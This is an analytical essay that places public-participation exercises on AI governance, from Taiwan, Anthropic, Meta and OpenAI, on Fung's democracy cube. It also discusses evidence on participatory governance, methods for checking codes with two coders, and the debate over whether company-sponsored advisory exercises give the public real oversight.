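Government sponsors are rare in this field, and Taiwan's is the main example. *Digital Democracy in the Age of AI*, a speech Tang gave as digital minister, apparently in 2023, describes how the Ministry of Digital Affairs worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to hold "Alignment Assemblies" on AI. A Polis round ran through July and set the agenda for face-to-face workshops in August and September. The ministry's version of Polis supported outside sign-on systems so organizers could check that participants were real people.

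The Polis round was open to self-selected participants, who expressed preferences, and its results had a definite use in the next stage. Tang also hoped that the records of the whole process, published as open data, would help train language models that reflect Taiwan's experience. Nobody was obliged to use them that way, so the authority code is "communicative influence" for AI developers and "advice" for the ministry.

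In 2024 Taiwan's government sponsored an online deliberation on information integrity, roughly how to keep what people read online trustworthy. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists it as the "Taiwan Deliberative Poll on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity". The title suggests a different subject from Meta's forums, where Meta asked how people want a chatbot to behave. Taiwan's participants considered AI partly as a tool against misleading information.

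The name "deliberative poll" largely settles a process's place on the second axis, because it implies briefing and discussion. The name doesn't settle the first axis, since Fung assumed a random draw but Meta's forum followed the same method and recruited from an opt-in panel. The code "random selection" for Taiwan's event is therefore provisional. It is correct only if the organizers drew people by lot from something close to the whole population, such as a list of telephone numbers.

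On the third axis, having a government as sponsor does not by itself give the participants more authority. A law on online platforms binds every company that operates in the country, while Meta's forum could at most change Meta's products, but this is a difference in the sponsors' power. The participants were still giving advice unless the government had promised beforehand to carry out their recommendations, and even then the legislature would have had to agree, as in British Columbia. If a law followed that matched their views, it would go in the influence column.

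### The AI exercises compared

The table covers the exercises described so far in which members of the public gave views on how AI should behave, or how governments should regulate or use it. The codes apply only to the main public stage of each exercise. The table leaves out laboratory tests of a method, such as the Habermas Machine, and projects known only from a single feature, such as Collective Dialogues. The last column gives the confidence in each of the three codes, in the order of the axes.

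| Exercise | Sponsor and date | Selection | Communication; joint decision | Authority | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Public (Polis rounds) | OpenAI grant, 2023 | Open, self-selected, partly through networks | Expressing preferences; arguably aggregation | Advice at most | High, medium, medium |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic with the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | Open, targeted (paid quota panel) | Expressing preferences; aggregation | Advice (adopted by default in a research model) | High, medium, medium |
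| Alignment Assemblies (Polis round) | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, apparently 2023 | Open, self-selected | Expressing preferences; aggregation (of topics for workshops) | Advice | Medium, medium, medium |
| Community Forum on generative AI | Meta, October 2023 | Open, targeted (opt-in panel) | Developing preferences; none | Advice | High, high, high |
| Deliberative poll on information integrity | Taiwan's government, 2024 | Random selection (provisional) | Developing preferences; none | Advice | Low, medium, low |
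| Second Community Forum on generative AI | Meta, October 2024 | Open, targeted | Developing preferences; none | Advice | Medium, high, high |
| Survey on the Model Spec | OpenAI, 2025 | Open, probably targeted | Expressing preferences; none | Advice | Low, high, high |
| Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents | Six companies, November 2025 | Open, targeted | Developing preferences; none | Advice or communicative influence | Medium, high, low |
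| vTaiwan consultation on AI regulation (Polis round) | vTaiwan, by 2025 | Open, self-selected | Expressing preferences; aggregation (to choose topics for a meeting) | Advice | Medium, medium, low |

The communication codes are generally the most reliable, since a platform's rules show whether people could read, discuss and reconsider. The selection codes are less reliable because organizers tend to report that a sample was representative and say less about how people came to be in it.

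The exercises occupy a small part of the cube. All are advisory or nearly so. On the participant selection axis, they fall in the two open positions, with Taiwan's deliberative poll as a possible exception. On the communication and decision axis, they range from expressing preferences to aggregation. The only ones that reached aggregation did so through Polis, which uses a formula to combine participants' responses.

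The empty regions are much larger. No exercise in the table gave participants a share in governing or direct authority over a model that the public uses. None had participants deliberate until they reached a joint decision. No company in the table drew its participants by lot from a whole population. Organized stakeholders, such as teachers' unions or patients' groups, were not the main participants in any exercise, though Taiwan's organizers invited some to meetings.

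Some of these gaps may be closing. In June 2026, Rose named several newer American efforts, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI, and classified these two as citizens' assemblies. Members of citizens' assemblies usually write their recommendations together and vote on them, which would be coded as "deliberation" on the second axis. If the organizers drew the members by lot, the code on the first axis would be "random selection". But the name alone is not enough evidence to add either effort to the table, as Meta's version of the deliberative poll shows. Frazier's proposed council of 100 randomly selected Americans would go further by adding direct authority over the choice of a constitution, but it has not been created.

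Some positions on the cube would suit few decisions about AI, so a gap is not necessarily a defect. But the lack of binding exercises is probably not an accident. Eight of the nine exercises had a sponsor that would have had to give up some of its own power to move along the third axis, and the ninth, vTaiwan's, had no power over AI companies to give up.

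## Checking a placement: overlapping axes and missing features

Overlap between the axes, as well as sponsors' reluctance, may explain why the AI exercises fill so little of the cube. If participants who discuss more always hold more power, the second and third axes measure much the same thing, and a coder can guess an exercise's position on one from its position on the other.

The conference paper *Populating the Democracy Cube* (Newig, Brinkmann and Hille, 2023) is the main empirical test of the cube so far. It covers 305 cases of participatory governance from 22 countries and measures how much power participants had over the result (close to Fung's authority), how much they interacted, and who took part. Power and interaction were highly correlated, and few cases combined a lot of power with little interaction, or the reverse. Those two corners of the cube were still practically empty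 when the researchers averaged the scores for each format, such as hearings, roundtables and referendums.

The abstract gives no coefficient for the correlation, and the paper doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. But the data are in a German archive, and registered users can download them, according to *SCAPE database on participatory and non-participatory environmental decision-making* (Newig, Jager and colleagues, 2021). An outsider could therefore calculate the coefficient.

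### How the researchers turned case studies into numbers

Kochskämper's dissertation, *Understanding Learning in Water Governance* (2021), which includes one of the team's earlier articles, explains how the team built the dataset. They searched for published accounts of environmental decisions until searches turned up no new cases, and found over 2,000 cases in more than 3,300 texts. They included theses and reports as well as journal articles, to avoid collecting mostly success stories. They then discarded cases with too little information and drew their sample at random from the remaining 639.

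Three trained raters read and scored each case separately, mostly on scales from 0 to 4, and recorded how good the information behind each score was. They then met to correct errors and discuss different interpretations, but they did not have to agree. The final score is an average of the three, with more weight given to better-documented scores. Some of the team's papers list 307 cases because two were entered in the database twice. Jager, Newig and colleagues (2021) repeated one of the published analyses without the duplicates and reached the same conclusions (*Corrigendum to: Pathways to Implementation*).

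Kochskämper gives 0.79 for both the raters' reliability and their agreement, where 1 would be perfect. Raters can be reliable without agreeing. If one scores three cases 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 2, 3 and 4, their reliability is high because they put the cases in the same order, but they never give a case the same score. Both figures describe the whole dataset, so they don't show how well the raters did on power or interaction in particular.

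The raters' scales also differ from Fung's axes in ways that affect the correlation. In the earlier article, the researchers measured communication by combining three scores: how much relevant information participants received, how much input they gave, and how much two-way dialogue there was. None of these scores covers whether participants went on to vote, bargain or reach an agreement, which is half of Fung's second axis.

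Public agencies also get different placements under the two schemes. Fung treats an agency's staff as its participants, so an agency that decides alone has the most intensive mode and the most authority. The Leuphana team asked what participants from outside could do. Outsiders can do nothing when an agency decides alone, so the case should score at or near zero on both scales. The database deliberately includes ordinary administrative decisions, and every case with hardly any participation strengthens the correlation, because absent people can neither talk nor decide. If the 2023 paper used the same scales, it tested a scheme similar to the cube rather than the cube itself.

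### One thing or two?

Power and interaction may be correlated because they are two names for the same thing, roughly how seriously a process takes its participants, or because they are separate but designers rarely combine much of one with little of the other.

Fung's text gives the first reading some support. He writes that forums that mainly affect participants, rather than policy, use only the three modes of communication, not the three modes of decision making. This rules out three of the 30 combinations of his six modes and five levels of authority: individual education with aggregation, with deliberation, and with technical expertise.

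The definitions rule out six more combinations. Participants can't hold direct authority unless they reach some joint result for the authorities to carry out, so a group that only listens or only expresses or develops preferences can't have it. The same goes for cogoverning. That brings the total to nine of the 30 combinations. All nine lie toward the two corners that Newig and colleagues found nearly empty, so some of the overlap between the axes is built into the cube.

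Splitting the second axis into a communication code and a joint decision code removes most of this built-in overlap. A binding online vote can then be coded as "expressing preferences" for communication, "aggregation" for the decision and "direct" for authority. Fung's remark about forums without influence isn't logically necessary either. The groups that tested the Habermas Machine chose a joint statement by ranking drafts, though no policy depended on their choice.

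The second reading requires that designers have a reason to avoid the empty corners, and there are at least two. Fung points out that residents may be reluctant to spend time on something like Chicago's police meetings unless they are confident that their deliberations will lead to action. Officials are presumably reluctant to hand a decision to people who haven't studied it. Pressures like these make two different things rise together, as the floor area and rent of apartments do.

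One result from the same database favors this reading. Newig, Jager and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in participatory environmental governance*, examined what makes a final decision more likely to use participants' local knowledge or contain a new solution. With other factors held constant, power had a positive effect (0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of power) and intensity of communication had a negative one (−0.16). If both variables measured the same thing, their effects should not have opposite signs. This is only moderate evidence, because regressions on highly correlated variables can produce opposite signs by accident, and a third variable in the model, the use of structured methods such as professional facilitation, also concerned communication.

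#### The effect of coding whole cases

The unit that the raters coded may also explain part of the correlation. They gave one set of scores to each decision-making process, from its start to the final decision. In British Columbia's electoral reform, the Citizens' Assembly had long discussions but no final say. If the stages are coded separately, the assembly leans toward one of the sparse corners and the referendum sits in the other. A rater who scored the whole process could easily rate it high on both scales.

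The selection of cases may also matter. The team defined a case as a process that aimed at a collectively binding decision. This excludes events held only to learn what people think after a discussion, which are the most likely to combine plenty of talk with little power.

Another possible cause is the raters' general impression of a case. Each rater scored both power and interaction from the same texts, and someone who has just read that residents ran a project well may slightly overrate how much the residents discussed. Averaging three raters' scores reduces individual errors but not an error all three share.

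#### Evidence from the AI exercises

Four of the nine AI exercises had participants develop their preferences, and five had them mainly express preferences, yet all nine were advisory or nearly so. The amount of discussion varied a good deal while authority hardly changed, so the two are not the same thing.

Payment may be part of the explanation. People who are paid for their time, as in deliberative polls, have a reason to attend a weekend of discussion even if the sponsor promises only to listen. Payment removes the pressure Fung described in Chicago.

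The nine exercises can't settle the matter, because a correlation needs variation in both variables and authority barely varied. They also provide no evidence about the opposite corner, with much authority and little discussion. Facebook's user votes are the clearest candidate among technology companies, but they never became binding. Still, the second reading seems better. In practice, each code therefore needs its own evidence, and a coder should never infer authority from the length of the discussion.

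### Who sits at the table

Newig and colleagues found the first axis the hardest to express as a scale from less to more, and replaced it with several measures, including the number of participants, the share who were professionals, and whether recruitment was targeted or open. Some of these measures correlated with power, but the cases were spread more evenly than in the comparison of power and interaction.

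Fung's eight methods run from exclusive to inclusive, an order that is easy to mistake for one of representativeness. Numbering them from 1 to 8 would put Meta's 2023 forum and vTaiwan's consultation on Uber one step apart, but that distance would have no meaning, so the recording sheet should give the method's name rather than its number.

Schrögel and Kolleck, who adapted Fung's cube to public participation in science, also ask what "inclusiveness" in the selection of participants means and how to measure it. They chose the cube because they wanted a model that describes forms of participation without first deciding which are good.

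### What the cube leaves out

Even a placement that two careful coders agree on omits things that a reader may need. Several other schemes supply some of them.

#### Who decides what is open to discussion

Meta's 2023 forum has a more intensive code on the communication axis than Anthropic's Polis round, but Meta's participants could only rate the organizers' proposals, while Anthropic's could add their own.

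Delgado and colleagues make this one of four questions about participation in AI design: why it is needed, what is on the table, who is involved and what form it takes. For each question, practice can range from consulting people to letting them own the project. What is on the table varies a lot between traditions. In social choice methods, which combine people's rankings mathematically, experts often fix the alternatives beforehand. In participatory action research, the people studied help decide what the research is about. Critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people can only choose among options that others have defined.

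Delgado and colleagues applied their questions to 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory AI, and interviewed 12 of the researchers. Most projects consulted people about particular details of a system but did not let them make the main design decisions. Researchers often wanted to do more but lacked the time or money.

On the recording sheet, the rows for choosing the question and writing the seed statements partly capture this, because they show who set the agenda and at what stage. A note in the row for taking part, either "could add options" or "could only rate them", also helps.

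#### Why the sponsor wants participation

Dean (2017), in *Beyond radicalism and resignation*, criticizes typologies based on design features, including the one in Fung's 2003 article. He grants that such a typology is acceptable to more people because it takes no view of what participation is for. But the same design can mean different things to different sponsors. Participatory budgeting, for example, changed considerably as it spread from Brazil to European cities.

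Dean sorts participation by two questions. Do participants defend their own interests against one another (agonistic), or look for what is good for everyone (solidaristic)? And does somebody else fix the terms, such as who takes part and what they discuss (prescribed), or do participants work these out themselves (negotiated)? The answers give four types:

| | Agonistic | Solidaristic |
|---|---|---|
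| **Prescribed** | Arbitration and oversight | Knowledge transfer |
| **Negotiated** | Choice and voice | Collective decision-making |

In knowledge transfer, officials invite the public to take part because it has knowledge they lack, and then weigh what they hear against other evidence. Dean describes these participants as "information units" whose contributions experts interpret. In collective decision-making, there is no division between those who govern and those who are governed, and participants have equal power over the result. Choice and voice covers people who pursue their own interests and have some control over the terms, perhaps parents who choose between schools or press one to improve. Arbitration and oversight would fit a lay panel that hears both sides of a complaint under rules it did not make.

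Anthropic's public constitution is knowledge transfer in Dean's typology. The organizers set the terms, so the exercise was mostly prescribed, although people could add statements. It was also more solidaristic than agonistic, since participants voted on how a chatbot should treat everyone and the score favored statements that both opinion groups liked. Participants never met, though, so any solidarity was weak. The later editing by staff fits knowledge transfer well, because experts also select and reword evidence.

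But the instructions had promised participants a part in the company's decisions, which describes collective decision-making. A participant who believed that promise could reasonably object to the rewording, while someone who thought of the votes as evidence would see nothing wrong. On the cube, this looks like a disagreement about the authority code. Dean's scheme explains that the dispute arose because the organizers described one type of participation and ran another.

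His categories require a coder to judge the spirit in which people took part, and the evidence for that is usually weaker than the evidence for who was invited. A second coder might well call the same round agonistic, since two of its seed statements set individual liberty against the common good.

#### Who controls the platform

In *Online participation. A three-dimensional approach to study digital political platforms*, Fabrizio Li Vigni proposes a different cube for online participation, based on 40 interviews with developers, officials, activists and others who work on such platforms. It has these three axes:

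- Political governance: informative, consultative or co-decisional
- Software affordances, meaning what the software lets people do: unilateral, interactive or deliberative
- Infrastructure, meaning who owns the servers and services: private, public or commons (shared, and run by neither a company nor the state)

The first axis resembles Fung's authority, and the second partly covers his modes of communication. The third has no counterpart in Fung's cube and matters most when a result is in doubt. The Five Star Movement, an Italian party, used to hold its members' votes on a platform called Rousseau. A private firm had sole control of the voter database and the voting records, and no outsider could audit them. On Fung's cube, such a vote could have the same placement as one that anybody can recount.

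Li Vigni places vTaiwan between consultative and co-decisional on the first axis and between unilateral and interactive on the second. He calls it public on the third. Volunteers run some of its servers and government bodies run others, and the volunteers sometimes struggle to get data from government staff.

This scheme has no axis for who takes part, so a platform used only by party members could get the same position as one open to a whole country. The order of its categories also reflects a preference for shared ownership, which Li Vigni acknowledges by calling the tool both analytical and normative. For AI exercises, it is probably enough to add a line to the recording sheet stating who ran the software and whether outsiders can get the raw votes.

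#### Separate axes for communication and decision

Elstub and Escobar's 2019 typology separates how people communicate from how they decide, for much the same reason that the recording sheet has two codes. They developed it for democratic innovations, which they define as practices and institutions that give citizens a deeper role in governance "by increasing opportunities for participation, deliberation and influence" (quoted in Escobar and Bua's 2025 *Democratic innovation for change*). The main families of democratic innovation are mini-publics, participatory budgeting, collaborative governance, referendums and citizens' initiatives.

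A family name is quick to assign and easy to understand, but it leaves out the details that make AI exercises hard to place. Meta's forums and a citizens' assembly could both count as mini-publics, although only the assembly's members write recommendations together. Anthropic's Polis round doesn't fit comfortably in any of the five families.

### Checking codes with a second coder

All the placements of AI exercises so far come from one reading of the evidence. Research databases require more. Contributors to the Collaborative Governance Case Database (2020) spend about four hours on a survey for each case, may answer "Don't Know", and rate their confidence after each of its eight sections. Another researcher reviews the description before it enters the database. The Leuphana team went further and used three separate raters. Two coders are a reasonable compromise for checking a dozen AI exercises,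 and the procedure can be short.

1. **State the unit.** Write down the stage, the dates and the action that the authority code refers to. "Anthropic's exercise" is too vague, because it could mean training the research model or changing the product.
2. **Code separately.** Both coders use the same documents and neither sees the other's codes. Ideally, neither has worked for the sponsor. They should code one axis for all the exercises before starting the next, so that a good impression of one exercise doesn't carry over from its discussion to its authority.
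3. **Give a reason for each code.** One sentence and the name of a document will do. If the only available reason for an authority code is that people discussed the matter for a long time, the code has no support.
4. **Record confidence separately.** The Leuphana team kept the score and the quality of the information apart on purpose, so that thin information wouldn't influence the score itself. Here, "high" can mean that a document states the fact outright, "medium" that the coder inferred it from the rules, and "low" that it is an informed guess. Below that, the entry is "no evidence".
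5. **Compare.** Correct plain mistakes, such as a misread date. Where the coders still disagree, keep both codes.

Two entries for Meta's 2023 forum could look like this, with the second survey as the stage and Meta's design of its own chatbots as the action:

| Axis | Code | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant selection | Open, targeted (opt-in panel) | The polling company drew people from panels that they had joined themselves | High |
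| Authority | Advice | Meta said beforehand that the method helps it consider different perspectives, and promised nothing more | High |

#### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of codes on which the coders agree, but it can be misleading when nearly every case has the same code, as with authority in the AI exercises. The following numbers are invented. Two coders have each coded the authority of 20 public stages, and only two codes came up:

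| | Coder B: advice | Coder B: communicative influence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: advice** | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| **Coder A: communicative influence** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | 18 | 2 | 20 |

They agree on 18 of 20 stages, or 90 percent. But each of them wrote "advice" nine times out of ten, so they would often have agreed even if they had assigned their codes at random in those proportions. Both would have written "advice" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time and "communicative influence" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time, which makes 82 percent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually achieved:

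(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the coders had used each code for half of the stages and still agreed on 18, chance agreement would have been 50 percent and kappa 0.80.

With so few cases, kappa is also unstable. If coder B changed the stage that only B had called communicative influence to advice, the coders would agree on 19 of 20 stages, chance agreement would be 86 percent, and kappa would jump to about 0.64. Publishing the whole table is therefore better than relying on either percentage agreement or kappa alone.

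Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally. On the authority axis, confusing advice with direct authority is a worse mistake than confusing advice with communicative influence, and weighted kappa can account for this. Weighting makes little sense for participant selection, because the distances between its methods have no meaning.

When two careful coders keep disagreeing, a vague definition is usually the cause. In the invented example, both disagreements concern the line between advice and communicative influence, so the coders should first write down what counts as a sponsor's commitment to receive the results. They can then recode all 20 stages, because the new rule may also change some they had agreed on. If they still disagree about a stage, they record it on the sheet as "advice / communicative influence", with each coder's reason.

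## Judging whether the position suits the purpose

Two coders can agree on every placement and still disagree about whether an exercise was a good way to involve the public. To judge that, one has to know what the exercise was for. Fung starts from the deficiency that participation should remedy, and argues that illegitimacy, injustice and ineffectiveness each call for a different region of the cube. (Fung's 2003 article also listed public accountability and popular mobilization among the purposes.)

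| Purpose | What is wrong | Who should take part | Communication and decision | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Officials have misread the public | A random sample, or an open group with targeted recruitment | Developing preferences | Advice is often enough |
| Justice | Some groups cannot influence decisions that harm them | Everyone, with incentives for the disadvantaged to come | Aggregation is enough | Direct |
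| Effectiveness | An agency lacks the information, ideas or resources to solve a problem | A few committed lay stakeholders | Deliberation | Cogoverning |

Fung's claim that no single design can serve all three purposes rests mainly on a conflict between effectiveness and justice. Reducing street crime effectively, for example, takes people who will give many hours and learn a specialized subject, and few people will. Justice usually requires large numbers of people with diverse perspectives, including those with little time. A process with several stages can make the conflict easier to manage by giving different people the detailed study and the final decision. In British Columbia, 160 assembly members studied the options, and then all voters could take part in the decision.

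### Legitimacy: when officials misread the public

Fung calls a policy legitimate when citizens have "good reasons to support or obey it". A policy can be legitimate without being popular, since people can have good reasons to obey a tax they dislike. The problem he has in mind is an unintended rift between officials and the public, which can also open over issues that cut across party lines. Deliberative polls are meant to repair this rift.

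Officials in the Idaho town that used Study Circles opened a second track for issues that might prove controversial, or where they had little sense of public feeling. There they replaced the usual hearing with small facilitated groups. They recruited residents with diversity in mind and gave them material on the options and their trade-offs. According to Fung, the circles helped the town reach consensus on matters that had divided it, such as school funding bonds, student discipline and growth.

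The officials kept the final decision, which did little harm because they wanted to know what residents thought and were ready to act on it. But advice is enough only when officials are mistaken about what residents want. Officials who already know, and prefer something else, are unlikely to change course because a panel tells them again.

### Justice: Porto Alegre's participatory budget

Fung traces much injustice to political inequality. Rich donors influence campaigns, and a few large producers can organize more easily than millions of consumers. Participation can help by putting public pressure on officials or by letting participants decide in their place.

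In Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, the city council and its financial experts used to control the capital part of the city's budget, which pays for investments such as sewers and roads. They worked under a system of clientelism, in which politicians trade public works for support. The left-wing Workers' Party won the city government in 1989, partly on a promise to empower community organizations, and over the next two years it replaced this system with the participatory budget. Under the new system, residents and civic associations meet in neighborhood and citywide assemblies every year to set priorities, which the process combines into one budget.

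Fung reports that the share of neighborhoods with running water rose from 75 to 98 percent and sewer coverage from 45 to 98 percent, while the number of families offered housing assistance grew 16-fold. These are before-and-after figures, with no comparison to similar cities that kept the old system. A left-wing party might have built many of the same sewers without any assemblies, so we can't tell from these figures how much participation contributed.

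The case for direct authority doesn't depend on those figures, because in a clientelist city the people who would receive the public's advice benefit from ignoring it. Fung's reason for making deliberation optional is also persuasive. Residents without sewers already knew they wanted them and needed a process that counted their votes.

### Effectiveness: Chicago's police beats

An agency can be fair and widely trusted and still fail to solve a problem. When Chicago's police department opened meetings in its 280 beats, according to Fung, it gained several things that officers couldn't easily supply themselves:

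- Officers had to look beyond routine patrols, emergency calls and investigations after the fact.
- Residents often had different priorities from the police.
- Residents could watch a park, a liquor store or a drug house far more closely than a few thinly spread officers.
- Joint plans drew in other city services, such as building inspectors, city attorneys and the parks department.

More than one in ten residents said in surveys that they had attended a beat meeting, but only the few regulars needed a share of the power, because they learned by trying things out with the police, which nobody can do by submitting a report. In the case studies Fung cites, beats with good facilitation and support from the police and community organizations produced innovative and effective strategies, though he gives no crime figures.

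Relying on a few regulars is risky because the people who come every month may be homeowners who want the police to clear teenagers off the corner, and the teenagers are unlikely to be there.

### How well the claims hold up

Fung explains that he picked real cases that had advanced each value, worked out which design features had helped, and marked those features on the cube. This makes the regions plausible, but it leaves out failures, such as any participatory budget that had the same place on the cube as Porto Alegre's and achieved nothing.

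#### Legitimacy and justice in 2015

When Fung returned to the subject in 2015, the search for legitimacy had become the strongest motive for new forms of participation, but its effect was still "unclear", in the words of his abstract. His main examples concerned electoral rules, where politicians have an interest in the outcome. In California, a commission of 14 citizens drew 177 electoral districts in 2011, after 70 public hearings and about 22,000 written comments. In a poll, a third of Californians knew of its work, and among those who did, approval outnumbered disapproval by two to one. A commission can hardly make a decision legitimate to people who have never heard of it, and at most about 22 percent of those polled both knew of this one and approved of it.

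Members of Ontario's citizens' assembly backed a new voting system by 94 to 8, but 63 percent of the province's voters rejected it. In British Columbia's second referendum on the single transferable vote, in 2009, 62 percent voted against it. These results make it hard to argue that people will accept a proposal because citizens like themselves wrote it. Losing a referendum doesn't make an assembly illegitimate, though, since the voters may simply have disagreed with its proposal.

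Fung also qualified his earlier view of authority. A body that only advises politicians can do little for legitimacy when people distrust those politicians. This is why he approves of California giving its commission direct power over the maps, and of the Canadian provinces sending their assemblies' proposals to the voters. Advice therefore suits officials whom people trust but who are out of touch, while officials whom people suspect of self-interest need to give up some control.

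The 2021 article *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* is similarly cautious, describing the evidence that participation confers legitimacy as emerging but not comprehensive.

There had been the least progress on justice. Fung explains that Porto Alegre's original budget used a formula to give more money to neighborhoods with worse infrastructure. As the method spread to other cities, reformers often adopted it for civic education or to win public support, and left the formula out. PB Network's *Decaffeinated participation* quotes him as saying that participatory budgeting has "no necessary bias toward social justice."

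The formula doesn't appear on any of the three axes. Two cities that let open assemblies decide a budget can have identical placements even if only one sends more money to poor neighborhoods. Direct authority may be necessary for justice in cases like Porto Alegre's, but it isn't sufficient. Fung concludes that the obstacle to such a process is mainly political, because most people with the power to set one up have other aims.

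#### Effectiveness and the evidence on outcomes

Fung was more hopeful about effectiveness, though one of his best examples lies well outside the region of the cube he had drawn for it. A network of about 65 American hospitals and clinics gave children with a chronic bowel disease digital tools to record their diet, energy and treatment, and connected them with one another and with their doctors. The share of patients in remission rose from 55 percent before 2007 to 78 percent in 2011, though other improvements in care may explain part of the rise. The patients contributed to a common solution without meeting to deliberate or sharing formal power, so relying on a few committed stakeholders is not the only way to improve a service.

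Broader evidence is scarce. According to *How do environmental governance processes shape evaluation of outcomes by stakeholders*, a 2017 paper, writers often presume the benefits of participation and rarely prove them. The Leuphana team provided better evidence in 2023, using the 305 environmental cases on which it had also tested the cube's axes. To find out what made the environmental provisions in plans, agreements and permits stronger, the researchers examined three design features: participants' power over the decision, the intensity of communication, and how well the process represented the different stakeholder groups.

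All three features made a difference, even after the researchers controlled for the goals of the agency in charge. This matters because an agency that already wants strict rules may be more willing to share power with people who want them too. Power was the most stable predictor of strong provisions. More intense communication predicted stronger provisions for nature conservation but not for environmental health. The results mostly held across a wide range of contexts, although some conditions changed the effect of participation.

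Power is the most stable predictor, though its effect in the team's 2019 study of local knowledge and new solutions was useful but modest. One standard deviation more power would move a case from the middle of the ranking to about the 59th percentile, if the outcomes follow a bell curve.

The 2019 study also raises a doubt about whether deliberation helps by teaching people something. In Fung's account of Chicago, people who discuss a problem learn from it and then act better, but none of the study's measures of learning had a significant effect on environmental outcomes once the researchers accounted for the process and its context. A smaller study by some of the same researchers fits Fung's account more closely, though it covers only three cases of water planning, too few to settle the matter. FDSD, the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, reports that the most effective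 plans in that study came from the process with two-way dialogue, good facilitation and voluntary commitments by the participants.

The 2023 study also found that participants' own environmental views strongly predicted the result, though the strength of the link varied considerably with context. Participants who cared about rivers presumably used their power to protect them, and people with other aims might have used it to weaken the plan. The choice of participants therefore matters more when a process gives them more authority.

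### What an AI developer lacks

Whether an AI exercise has the right position depends on what one thinks is wrong with the way developers now decide. If the problem is that they misjudge what people want, Fung's region for legitimacy fits, and a good survey or deliberative poll with only advisory power may be enough. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the people it surveyed largely agreed with its Model Spec. If the sample was fair, the company hadn't misread the public badly and could correct the remaining differences by editing the document. But a survey about a company's written rules can't detect disagreement about matters the rules leave out, such as whether to build a more powerful model.

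The complaint may instead be that a few companies hold great power and answer to nobody for it. This is closer to Fung's account of injustice, and his reasoning implies that companies will ignore advice whenever it conflicts with their interests. Facebook twice overrode majorities of more than 85 percent in 2012. However, OpenAI revised its Model Spec after its survey, and Anthropic adopted a principle on disability rights from its public constitution. Neither change obviously did much harm to the company's interests, so a better test would be whether a company follows a recommendation that delays a release or reduces revenue.

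Fung's justice argument is about officials who profit from excluding people, and a developer that sincerely wants to serve the public may not fit that description. The argument applies to the extent that the developer gains from the decision people object to.

Developers may also lack practical knowledge. A company can agree with nurses that its chatbot should give safe answers about medication and still not know how nurses use it on a night shift. Chicago's arrangement is the nearest model. Under a similar arrangement, a small group of nurses and patients would see the test results, propose changes with the engineers and check what happens. None of the nine AI exercises compared earlier took this form.

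### The dispute over advisory exercises

Critics of company exercises mostly assume that the problem is power. According to DemNext, Chwalisz asks whether a process commissioned by the organization it is meant to govern can ever be genuine oversight, or is only a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy. In *There's a model for democratizing AI*, an article in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell describes OpenAI's 2023 grant program as providing "a thin patina of legitimacy" without authoritative decisions.

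The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, calls such exercises "input without power" and compares OpenAI's program to market research. It adds that Anthropic's public constitution affected only part of the training and changed no other choice about the model. It also criticizes participants' statements, such as "AI should be more convenient", as signs that the organizers had told them too little about the task and the limits of language models. That criticism is fair for some statements, but another one it cites, that the AI should say when it doesn't know, is a sensible request. Better briefing would improve the statements, but Anthropic could still ignore them.

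If a company only wants to know what people think, market research is reasonable, and participants' lack of power is no defect. But OpenAI described a larger purpose. In its 2023 announcement, it said that the governance of the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight" and called its grants a step toward that. More recently, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presented collective alignment, its program of public input, as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. A survey that the company can disregard doesn't give anyone control, so by that standard the critics are right.

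One reply is that these are early pilots. OpenAI said in 2023 that it wanted to learn from the experiments and build something more ambitious. In February 2025 it was still describing pilot studies, now with around 1,000 people, as preparation for much broader public input. Testing a method before relying on it is sensible, and DemNext itself calls the exercises important building blocks. But the reply gets weaker with each advisory round, and it would be more convincing if a company said which result would lead it to try a binding round.

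Another reply is that the public learns something even when the sponsor promises nothing. Participants in deliberative polls learn a little about the technology, and published results give outsiders a standard for judging the company. Newsday makes the second point about an advisory commission on OpenAI's nonprofit, whose members included the labor organizer Dolores Huerta. The company didn't have to follow the commission's recommendations, but people may use them to judge it in the future. Such public pressure is Fung's other route to justice, and it works only if enough people hear of the recommendations and care about them.

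The most serious reply concerns safety. Suppose the public votes that a chatbot must answer all questions about household chemicals, and engineers then discover that a certain series of questions leads it to explain how to make a poisonous gas. A company bound by the vote would have to either leave the flaw unfixed until another vote or break its promise. It might also be unable to explain the danger to voters without telling attackers about it.

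This is a good argument against binding rules with no exceptions. It is much weaker against a rule that the company may tighten immediately, if the change lapses after, say, 60 days unless a public body confirms it. The argument also assumes that the company is more cautious than the public, but a developer racing a competitor may be less cautious. A vote that could only make safety rules stricter would avoid most of the danger.

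Some writers would rather work through government or binding rules. The Odyssean Institute quotes the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who calls the democratization of AI "resource intensive" and "morally myopic" and would instead make existing government processes more democratic. One Project's *How to Make AI*, a proposal for letting the public set AI companies' goals, calls for binding standards and argues that a democratic origin would make them legitimate and harder for industry to capture. DemNext points to local governments, with more than 150 documented examples of local AI governance. A government can enforce its rules against an unwilling company, which is an advantage if the complaint is about unaccountable power but matters much less if the company has only misread its users.

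### From a problem to a design

The reasoning can be put in the form of a short procedure.

1. Name the decision and the people who now make it.
2. Ask what would happen if those people knew exactly what the public wanted. If they would gladly change course, the problem is one of legitimacy, in the sense of an honest misunderstanding. If they would refuse because the present arrangement benefits them, it is injustice. If they share the public's aim but don't know how to achieve it, it is ineffectiveness.
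3. Look for evidence of that deficiency before designing anything. An ordinary survey or a record of past complaints may be enough.
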